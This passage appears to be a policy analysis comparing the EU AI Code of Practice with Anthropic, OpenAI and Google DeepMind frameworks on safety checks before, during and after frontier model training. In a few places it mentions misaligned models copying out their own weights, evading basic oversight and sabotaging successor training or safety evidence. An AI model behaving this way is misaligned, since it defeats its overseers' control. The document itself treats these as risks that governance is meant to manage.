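A provider must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to train the model. The provider may argue, with evidence such as forecast test scores, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Planned safeguards are not grounds for exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

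The Code also requires signatories to have confirmed their safety framework no later than four weeks after notification or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first.

Suppose Company A settles its compute budget on 1 March and plans to start pre-training on 1 April. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it has until 12 April to confirm its framework, eleven days after the run starts. A company can therefore meet every deadline and still start a large run without a confirmed framework. The two-week deadline matters more when a model unexpectedly crosses the compute threshold during post-training, shortly before release, because the provider may then have to postpone the release.

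These deadlines probably matter most for a company's first systemic-risk model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have frameworks and may only need to update them.

### Forecasts of the next risk tier

The Code requires a framework to divide each of the main systemic risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The framework also describes, in general terms, the safeguards the company would need at each tier.

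For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a signatory whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattack might estimate a 60% chance of reaching tier 3 within a year, based on recent test results and its planned compute.

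These forecasts are the Code's clearest requirement to think about dangers before they arise. However, they cover the company's future models in general, and the Code does not require the company to identify which planned run is likely to produce the tier 3 model. A forecast also does not automatically lead to a decision. It could force action once that model is in development, because the Code requires the company to take measures before proceeding if it expects the model's risks to become unacceptable soon.

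Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and made a related commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The Code keeps part of the older idea by requiring a tier that the model has not yet reached.

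### Thresholds as early hazard analysis

Unlike the engineers in the IEC's example, who know how fast the blade will turn before they design its brake, AI developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. Capability thresholds deal with this uncertainty by making the analysis conditional on the capabilities the model turns out to have.

Google's method is the closest to phase 3 of IEC 61508, hazard and risk analysis. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Those capabilities become a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

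Google then recommends a security level for the weights, which resembles phases 4 and 5, setting safety requirements and allocating them. It recommends level 2+ for a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to raise the expected severe harm, because such people are unlikely to be the attackers most capable of stealing the weights. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. The levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND and describe how strong an attacker the defences should withstand, whereas a safety integrity level under IEC 61508 sets a target for how rarely a protective function may fail.

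Anthropic likewise lists four capability thresholds in a table, which gives its own planned safeguards for each and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds serve much the same purpose. All three companies have considered the hazards before they train any particular model, and can reuse the analysis for the next one.

The later phases are less complete. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details of the evaluations or safeguards that future models will need. Google may choose the specific safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold. Waiting can help a company choose safeguards that suit the threat, but the protections it needs may then take longer to build than the time left before release. Under IEC 61508, engineers specify the safety functions, and how reliable they must be, before they build the protective system.

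Phase 2, scope definition, also differs because engineers applying IEC 61508 set the boundaries of one machine in its surroundings, while a threshold covers every future model a company might build. Companies do not have to revisit the analysis for each planned training run, even if the new model will have an unusual design or training method. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory to reassess its framework if it foresees that a material change in how it develops models could make the models' risks unacceptable.

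### Decisions before a run starts

Neither Anthropic nor Google requires a specific safety decision before every large training run. OpenAI's published practice comes closer, but it concerns runs already under way.

Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise not to train without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, is responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Those decisions could include starting a training run, but the policy does not specify when approval is necessary.

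Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A second promise applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Either promise could prevent a training run from starting, but both depend on what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often be unable to determine.

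Google applies its risk process to checkpoints (copies of a model saved during or after training) and to later versions. It decides whether the risk is acceptable for *further* development or deployment, so the process can start only once a model exists.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run, which is normally part of post-training. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice, which suggests that its existing frameworks did not require it. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August could add such a rule.

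In its November post, OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and a network cut off from the outside. In practice, this containment has to be in place before training starts, but the first safety review the post describes comes when a model moves from research to internal use.

The Code's starting point is the hardest to determine. Signatories may proceed with a model's development only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This condition probably does not apply from the first day of pre-training, because the first full risk assessment that the Code definitely requires comes before the model goes on the market, and earlier checks happen at trigger points that the provider chooses. A provider could choose the start of pre-training as a trigger point, but the Code does not require it. A broader reading that covers the first day is still possible,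 since the Code is to be interpreted in light of its purpose.

### Data, small experiments and the choice to train

Data collection is a separate phase in the NIST framework and a separate process in ISO/IEC 5338. The AI Office's Code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, for instance to remove material that might teach a model to give a misleading account of its reasoning. It also lists reviewing the data for tampering as one way to gather information about risk.

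This is fairly weak evidence against the claim that the Code ignores everything before training. A provider that filters pre-training data has to do at least some of the filtering before the model learns from the data. But both items appear in lists of examples, so a signatory can use other methods, and filtering could equally apply to post-training data. A provider that filters its data must describe this in its Model Report, but the Code does not require the provider to approve the data before training.

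Google's framework gives checks for data tampering as an example of its level 2+ security. Anthropic's framework includes a plan to use AI to search the company's development records for training data that conflicts with the published principles for its Claude models. Neither framework makes the start of a training run depend on the results of these checks.

The most definite rules on data are in the Code's separate copyright chapter. Signatories that collect training material from the web must not bypass paywalls, and they must follow robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated programs should not access. These duties clearly apply before pre-training, but they protect copyright holders and do not address systemic risk.

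Small experimental runs fall outside the EU lifecycle. The European Commission notes that the large training run may follow smaller experiments, but it does not count compute for exploratory research that contributes only what people learn from it. Excluding small models makes sense as far as their own risks go, because they are usually less capable. But the experiments help a company choose the large model's design, and some designs may make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. The Code gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a company should report to the AI Office, but that report is due only around release, when changing the design could mean training the model again.

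Neither the Code nor any of the safety frameworks clearly requires a company to consider whether to train the model. IEC 61508 doesn't require a company to consider whether to build the blade machine either. The two AI references do cover this question, ISO/IEC 5338 at inception and the NIST framework in its initial go/no-go decision.

### Grades for the stage before training

The grades below are for the whole stage. Thresholds set in advance are graded only "mentioned" on their own, because they don't lead to a decision about a particular training run.

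| Document | Prepared before a run | First duty for a particular model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Thresholds and planned safeguards | Risk analysis once a model is in public use, or in internal use with significantly greater risks | Mentioned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Thresholds and the safeguards they call for | Safeguards before deployment if the model reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical | Mentioned |
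| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Parts of the Preparedness Framework's approach | Risk assessment of models in external use and, for some risks, internal use | Mentioned at most |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Capability levels and recommended security | Assessment of checkpoints, as appropriate | Mentioned |
| The Code | Risk tiers and forecasts, if the provider has already confirmed its framework | Continuous assessment from the start of pre-training | Mentioned |

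Anthropic's grade is debatable because its promises to delay could stop a training run before it begins. They would justify "covered" if they applied to every frontier model. The second OpenAI text has the lowest grade because OpenAI limits its risk processes to models already in use. The Code comes closest to "covered". It would earn that grade if signatories had to confirm their frameworks and judge the expected risks acceptable before pre-training began.

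## Checks during training

A pre-training run can last for months, and the model can do much more at the end than in the first week. A developer that tests only the finished model may learn too late that a dangerous model has been on its servers for weeks, where someone could have stolen it or, if it had access to tools, it could have done damage itself. The important questions at this stage are therefore what makes the developer test an unfinished model and whether a bad result can stop the run.

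### Trigger points under the Code

Signatories of the Code must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle. These evaluations are less thorough than the full systemic risk assessment before release, and automated tests can be enough. The provider chooses the trigger points, and the AI Office's text suggests six bases for choosing them. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

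| Basis | Example of a trigger point |
|---|---|
| Time | Three months have passed since the last evaluation |
| Training compute | Total compute has doubled since the last evaluation |
| Development stage | Pre-training ends |
| User access | Staff outside the research team start using the model |
| Inference compute | The model may spend ten times as much computation on each answer |
| Affordances | The model gets a web browser or the ability to run code |

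Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and affordances are the tools and permissions it has. An increase in either can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Most changes in access, inference compute and affordances happen after people start using the model, but reinforcement learning often gives a model tools to practise with, so a trigger based on affordances can also be met during training.

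*EU’s general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, places the lighter-touch evaluations early in the timeline, before the full assessment. The Code's fourth commitment governs the decision whether to continue training, so a bad result in one of these evaluations would stop a run only if it led the provider to conclude that the model's systemic risks were unacceptable or soon would be.

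The provider sets both the trigger points and the criteria for that judgement, so a provider that wanted few interruptions could space the triggers widely. The AI Office is the main check on this, since it receives the framework and can question the justification. Under the Code, signatories also need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate to the risks.

### The trigger points companies have published

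OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the framework it maintains for the Code. In the sections on risk assessment, OpenAI states that assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but gives no interval, amount of compute or milestone that would trigger it. The full version should contain trigger points, because the Code requires them, but the public can't see them.

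The Preparedness Framework is slightly more specific. If forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" to assess. After completing a post-training run, Google checks various checkpoints for significant gains in capability.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no trigger point during training, though Anthropic may name such points in the separate documents it keeps for legal requirements. Earlier versions of the policy included one that was more precise than anything in the companies' current frameworks.

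### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this test if its effective compute was at least four times as high, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met it needed a new comprehensive assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at any time, but otherwise no further testing was necessary.

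Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it. A model has four times the effective compute of an older model if it performs as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute. A company could achieve this by doubling the computation and using a training method that is twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, using data from areas such as coding and science, but described the method as an open research question.

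If the last fully assessed model had effective compute C₀ and the new one reaches C, the number of fourfold triggers is

⌊log₄(C / C₀)⌋

where the brackets mean the whole part of the number. A 64-fold increase gives exactly three triggers, at 4, 16 and 64 times C₀. A post-training run that adds 30% gives a ratio of 1.3, whose base-4 logarithm is about 0.19, so there are none. To cause a trigger by itself, post-training would have to quadruple the model's effective compute.

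If pre-training proceeds at a steady pace with no change in efficiency, the triggers come further and further apart. In a 120-day run that ends at 64 times C₀, the first trigger comes halfway through day 8, the second at the end of day 30 and the third when the run finishes. Anthropic wanted testing and the resulting decision to be complete within about a month of each trigger. The results of the first assessment could therefore arrive around day 38, a week after the second trigger, and the rule did not require training to stop during testing.

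A calendar rule gives a different pattern. The next table adds eight months of post-training to the same run and counts each interval from the first day of pre-training.

| Period | Rise in effective compute | Fourfold rule | Every six months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, months 1 to 4 | 64-fold | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Post-training, months 5 to 12 | 30% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole year | 83-fold | 3 | 2 | 4 |

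The compute rule triggers assessments during the rapid growth of pre-training but none during post-training. The six-month rule covers post-training but is too slow for that rapid growth. Anthropic used both because it had no good way to measure what fine-tuning and better prompting added. If every trigger restarts the six-month period, the combined rule gives four assessments over the year, three during pre-training and one around month ten.

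The count of zero for post-training also assumes that performance improves only as much as the extra compute would suggest, but reinforcement learning can improve a skill by much more. Because Anthropic defined effective compute by performance, a short run that greatly improved the model's coding could arguably have met the fourfold test. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute only in pre-training, so it might not have noticed that the test had been met.

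Version 1 of Anthropic's policy set a three-month interval between tests, which Anthropic dropped because it pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The earlier method also included a safety buffer, a sixfold margin in effective compute between a model that passes its tests and the capability threshold. If the next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold, the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts because Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to give a precise figure.

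### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

The fourfold rule called for an assessment, but a separate rule could require Anthropic to pause training. It applied if Anthropic had a model that required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects weights from most non-state attackers, but could not yet meet that standard or provide an adequate substitute. Anthropic would then compare any model in pre-training with the existing model, and pause training if the new model became at least as capable. Training could resume once the security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready.

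Version 3.0 replaced both rules with periodic Risk Reports in February 2026. Anthropic sets a coverage date for each report, no more than 30 days before publication. The reports don't have to cover a model that is still in training and that nobody uses yet. They can also be up to six months apart, so the 120-day run in the example could begin and end between two of them. Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use the reports to decide on development plans, so a report could affect a later run. But the schedule doesn't depend on how quickly a model in training is improving.

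Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped to build safeguards while its competitors continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where its specific promises to delay do not apply.

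Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

They also raise several objections. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments or competitors to act, which is unlikely to happen if Anthropic reports high risk but defends going ahead. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding comparable reports. And if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

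The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice, and they concluded that admitting this was better than retaining a pledge it would not follow.

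That defence is reasonable for the policy as a whole but less convincing for training. Risk Reports partly make up for the lost pledge once models are in use, because they give the public more information about them, but nothing in the new policy replaces a scheduled check during a training run. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to pause and kept the fourfold assessment, since testing a model during training does not put a company far behind its competitors.

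### Google DeepMind's early warnings

After a post-training run, Google first looks at the model's size, origins and results on general tests to see whether capabilities have increased materially since the last full assessment. It may also run short versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific dangerous abilities in its threat models.

Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. The threshold is meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It is much like the buffer in Anthropic's earlier method, but without a published number. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, Google may instead raise the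 alert threshold.

A model that has reached a critical level can continue in development if its weights are adequately secured. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For the levels concerning machine-learning research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but explicitly not for further development. Security below the level Google recommends can count as adequate, for example if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

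An early warning can therefore delay further training, but in practice only because someone might steal or tamper with the model. Anthropic's old pause rule worked the same way. Both policies treat a model in training mainly as something to protect from outsiders, which made more sense when such models could do little on their own.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

The Preparedness Framework has the firmest stopping rule of any current company document. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule is the same for all three tracked risks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development for models that reach Critical or that it forecasts will do so. These safeguards must protect against the model's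 own misaligned behaviour as well as malicious people.

This partly resolves the doubt about whether the framework contains a decision on development. The harder problem is detecting in time that a model has reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI requires its standard evaluations before deployment, but an earlier check happens only if it chooses a checkpoint to test. If it chose none, a model could cross that threshold halfway through training, and no finding would trigger the duty to halt.

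When OpenAI wrote version 2 in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Version 2 was still in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Version 2 described safeguards only up to the High standard.

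### The changes of August 2026

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned frontier run. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach in July and the evidence about Astra as its reasons. The new rules apply to only some kinds of work.

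| Work | Rule | What allows it to start or continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two-week pause | OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring |
| Largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | On hold | Evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended and the safeguards work |
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model | Monitoring required | No serious alert, or staff establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false |
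| Any other use of tools by Astra | Monitoring required | As above |
| All work with Astra, and other cyber-related work | Strictest security level | The work stays paused until it meets that level |

OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes. The model's behaviour, rather than its test scores, triggers this decision, which is much quicker than any in the published frameworks. The monitoring rule covers reinforcement learning and the use of tools, but does not appear to cover pre-training. OpenAI previously concentrated monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every training run with tools.

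OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. The pause doesn't fit that rule very well. OpenAI dates it from the Hugging Face incident, so it was at least partly a response to something other than a threshold. It also didn't halt all development, since some training and evaluation of Astra continued where it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because in August it had found only that Astra *might* be at Critical. It could also regard the new requirements as the missing Critical standard, but its August post does not describe them that way.

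The pause also provides some evidence on Anthropic's argument about competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, and contrasted it with Anthropic's withdrawn pledge. OpenAI evidently thought it could stop part of its training for two weeks without waiting for others to do the same. But Anthropic's concern is about a company that has to stop until it has built strong safeguards, which could take much longer.

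### Safety cases for runs in progress

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a more general check. A threshold rule lets training continue unless a test finds something dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show why continuing is safe, so a missing or inconclusive test counts against going ahead.

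OpenAI had already done something similar with the run it held back in August, using smaller runs to gather evidence before proceeding. The proposal would extend this to every frontier reinforcement learning run, including those for models below Critical, but not to pre-training.

### Training compared with the building phases

Training corresponds most closely to phase 10 of IEC 61508, realisation. Every phase in the standard ends with verification, so a company cannot space its checks further apart without redefining its phases. Among the company frameworks, the closest equivalent is Google's assessment after each post-training run. The standard's phases have no counterpart to triggers based on compute or elapsed time.

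Engineers verify that the blade machine's interlock does what its specification requires. An AI developer has no full specification of what a model should be able to do, and instead tests whether the model's capabilities exceed a limit, which can happen even if the model passes every test of usefulness.

The independent assessment that IEC 61508 requires can take place after engineers have built and installed the interlock, because the blade machine is harmless until someone switches it on. A model with access to tools can cause harm during reinforcement learning, a risk OpenAI recognised in its August restrictions. By the same reasoning, such a model should be assessed before the run, or at least before it continues. OpenAI's safety-case proposal is the closest to this, although the standard would also require the assessor to be somewhat independent of the people training the model.

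ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST framework place training in the building phase and testing in the next one. Both allow risk management at any time, but neither specifies a check partway through training. The Code and Google's framework do call for tests of an unfinished model.

### Grades for the training stage

Google's grade of "Covered" is the most doubtful. Its checks after post-training mainly determine whether a new version needs a full assessment before release, which is arguably not a decision about training. "Covered" is still the better grade because Google also applies its risk criteria to further development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is graded "Covered" only for models at Critical, and the August controls don't count because they are not part of the framework. The Code has the broadest coverage, though the amount of testing will depend on which trigger points a signatory chooses.

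| Document | What calls for a check during training | Whether the result can stop the run | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Nothing specific to training | Only under promises that depend on competitors, or at Anthropic's discretion | Mentioned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | A checkpoint OpenAI selects if it foresees severe risk before release | Yes, at Critical; at High, OpenAI requires security controls | Covered at Critical, otherwise mentioned |
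| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No published trigger point | OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable | Mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | The end of a post-training run | Yes, if the security of the weights is inadequate | Covered |
| The Code | Trigger points the provider defines and justifies | Yes, if the provider finds the systemic risks unacceptable | Covered |

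## Testing and use inside the company before release

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it to find out what it can do, and often start relying on it for real work. They may have it write code for the next model or run experiments overnight. Both testing and internal use can cause harm outside the company, but most of the duties in the Code and the frameworks are tied to release.

Anthropic expects that, in the near term, sabotage by a misaligned model will mostly be a concern for systems used extensively inside major AI companies. Such a system might be able to influence how the company trains its successors, or distort the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

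### The Code's rule on use

Under Measure 4.2 of the AI Office's Code, signatories may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". On this wording, a signatory can't let its own staff use a new model until it has judged the risks acceptable.

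Measure 1.2 makes it less clear whether a provider must assess a model's risks before staff start using it. It requires the full systemic risk assessment, the four-step process behind a Model Report, at least before a model goes on the market. A provider must repeat the assessment if something undermines the earlier conclusion, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market. The measure does not require a full assessment when internal use starts. If staff start using a model on 1 May and the company releases it on 1 September, the company could do the full assessment in August and still comply with Measure 1.2.

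The decision in May would then have to be based on less evidence. The Code's lighter-touch evaluations could provide some of that evidence, since the Code suggests user access as one basis for setting their trigger points. But Measure 4.1 requires a decision on acceptability to take into account at least the results of risk identification and risk analysis, the first two steps of the full assessment. The analysis includes state-of-the-art evaluations, for which the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

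A strict reader could conclude that the company must do most of the full assessment before internal use. But there would then be little reason for Measure 1.2 to make placement on the market the deadline for a first assessment.

The Code's principle of proportionality offers a practical compromise, in which the depth of an assessment should match the risk at that point in the lifecycle. A short assessment might be enough before a dozen researchers try out a model, but it would be much harder to defend before thousands of copies start doing research unattended.

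### The exclusion for research models

The Code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. Article 3(63) of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model within this exclusion isn't legally a general-purpose model, so Measure 4.2 does not apply to it.

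Two other provisions support a broad exclusion. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that never releases a model may never become its provider. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

How much internal use this exclusion covers depends on what "research" means. It could mean only research on the model, such as experiments and evaluations, which would not include using the model to draft the company's contracts. It could also include research done with the model, such as having it help design its own successor, which is one of the uses that most concern the developers. The narrower reading seems closer to the purpose of the exclusion, which is presumably to exempt experimental models until other people are exposed to them.

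Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

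An unreleased model that screens job applicants in Dublin would therefore probably count as placed on the market. A model that helps researchers in San Francisco train another model is a harder case, because their work may be essential to a future product but no customer depends on it yet.

### The case for an earlier duty

Providers' duty to notify the European Commission before training is complete would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release. The Commission also expects more thorough risk assessment before key decisions in the lifecycle, and giving a much more capable model to the whole research staff looks like one. The Code's recitals call for measures during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market".

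A less obvious argument relies on the Commission's broad definition of a model. The research exclusion covers only the period before a model is placed on the market. Company A, from the earlier example, might release its base model and later post-train a far more capable successor for its own staff. Under the Commission's definition, the successor is a version of a model already on the market, so the exclusion probably does not cover it.

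Measure 4.2 would then govern the staff's use of the successor. If the successor's new capabilities undermine the earlier case for acceptable risk, Company A must also carry out another full assessment. It would have a reasonable time to do this, unless it put the successor on the market, in which case it would have to finish the assessment first.

| Internal activity | Legal position of the model | Likely duty under the Code |
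|---|---|---|
| Staff run experiments on a newly pre-trained model | Probably excluded as research | None that clearly binds |
| Staff use a newly pre-trained model to automate AI research | Disputed | Acceptable risk before use, if the exclusion does not apply |
| Staff use a new version of a released model | Probably already on the market | Acceptable risk before use, and a full assessment if the earlier justification no longer holds |
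| The company uses a new model to run a process essential to a customer service | Counts as placed on the market | Full assessment and Model Report first |

A binding duty therefore seems likely for new versions of released models and for models that support a live service, but doubtful for a newly pre-trained model that only researchers use. This is strange, because a new pre-training run may increase capability more, and less predictably, than an update does.

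The AI Office would learn about most internal use after it happened, because the Model Report is due around release. The report has to describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and how the company decided to proceed. If the company never places the model on the market, the Code sets no deadline for sending the AI Office a report.

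### Security for unreleased weights

The AI Office's Code is more specific about security. Its Appendix 4 lists measures for "unreleased model parameters". This term also covers the weights of models that customers already use through an app, as long as nobody can download the weights. The appendix is therefore weaker evidence of regulation before release than it may seem.

Signatories must protect the weights against at least two kinds of attacker. One is an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The other is an insider, which can be an employee or the model itself.

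For stored weights, the appendix calls for a register of every device and location that holds a copy, an alert when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, and encryption with at least 256-bit security. The company may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not retain them. It must also restrict access to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised people and devices.

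People and software that work with the weights also need explicit authorisation, which the company must check at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools must review any software interface that can reach the weights, and the company should limit how fast data can leave through it. Employees and contractors who have access, or a reasonable prospect of getting it, need background checks. To reduce the risk that a model will copy out its own weights, signatories must use sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running software.

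A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and it may introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

These rules mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. A sandbox may also stop a model from attacking someone else's computers, but Appendix 4 does not list that as an objective. Such attacks would have to fall under the general duty to keep systemic risks acceptable, and it is uncertain whether that duty applies before release.

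### Google's review before high-risk use

Among the company frameworks, Google's has the clearest gate for internal use. It defines a high-risk internal deployment as one restricted to Google employees for a use that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine-learning research. The definition depends on the kind of work, so a small team's use of a model can qualify.

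Once a model reaches one of the capability levels for machine-learning research and misalignment, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. At a Critical Capability Level, it must also prepare a safety case. High-risk internal use may begin only after the appropriate governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google used to conduct such reviews only for external releases.

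Google also sets a lower level for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

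One of the gate's three weaknesses is that it does not apply to the levels for misuse, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For these, Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to stop employees from misusing a model.

A larger weakness is that the review depends on the model being found to have reached a relevant level, while the full capability assessment is due only before the first *external* deployment. Google's staff could therefore start using a new model for high-risk work before the assessment that would trigger the review. Google may well test earlier, and checks after post-training could reveal a large gain in capability.

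A model reaches the lower of the two critical levels for machine-learning research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. This can happen only after a period of internal use, so the review can control further use but comes too late for the use that showed how capable the model was.

### Anthropic's reports after use begins

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's policy requires its periodic Risk Reports to cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. This always includes models that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A greater risk from chemical or biological weapons does not by itself trigger this requirement.

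If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days rather than wait for its next report. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. For example, if staff start using a model on 1 June and Anthropic makes the determination on 20 June, the analysis is due by 20 July, seven weeks after staff started using the model.

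The Responsible Scaling Officer may have to approve internal use, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish an analysis first. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must review the decisions it made between reports to use such models, explaining how it made each one and whether the decision still appears reasonable given any important new information.

This gives outsiders a public account of particular decisions about internal use, which Google's framework does not promise. But this is weaker as a safety control, because if reviewers find a decision unreasonable, they can't undo what the model did in the meantime.

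Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. It says that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require internal rules that even a chief executive would find hard to get round. Its plan to use AI to search its own development records includes looking for concerning behaviour by people or models.

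### OpenAI's two texts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to significant agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, welcomes this broad scope. It also says version 2 handles internal use much better than the original framework, which had a single sentence on misalignment.

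According to the review, each of the three tracked risks has different consequences at the High threshold.

| Tracked risk at High | Security controls | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Against misuse, for external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Against misuse, for external deployment; probably also against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None clearly required |

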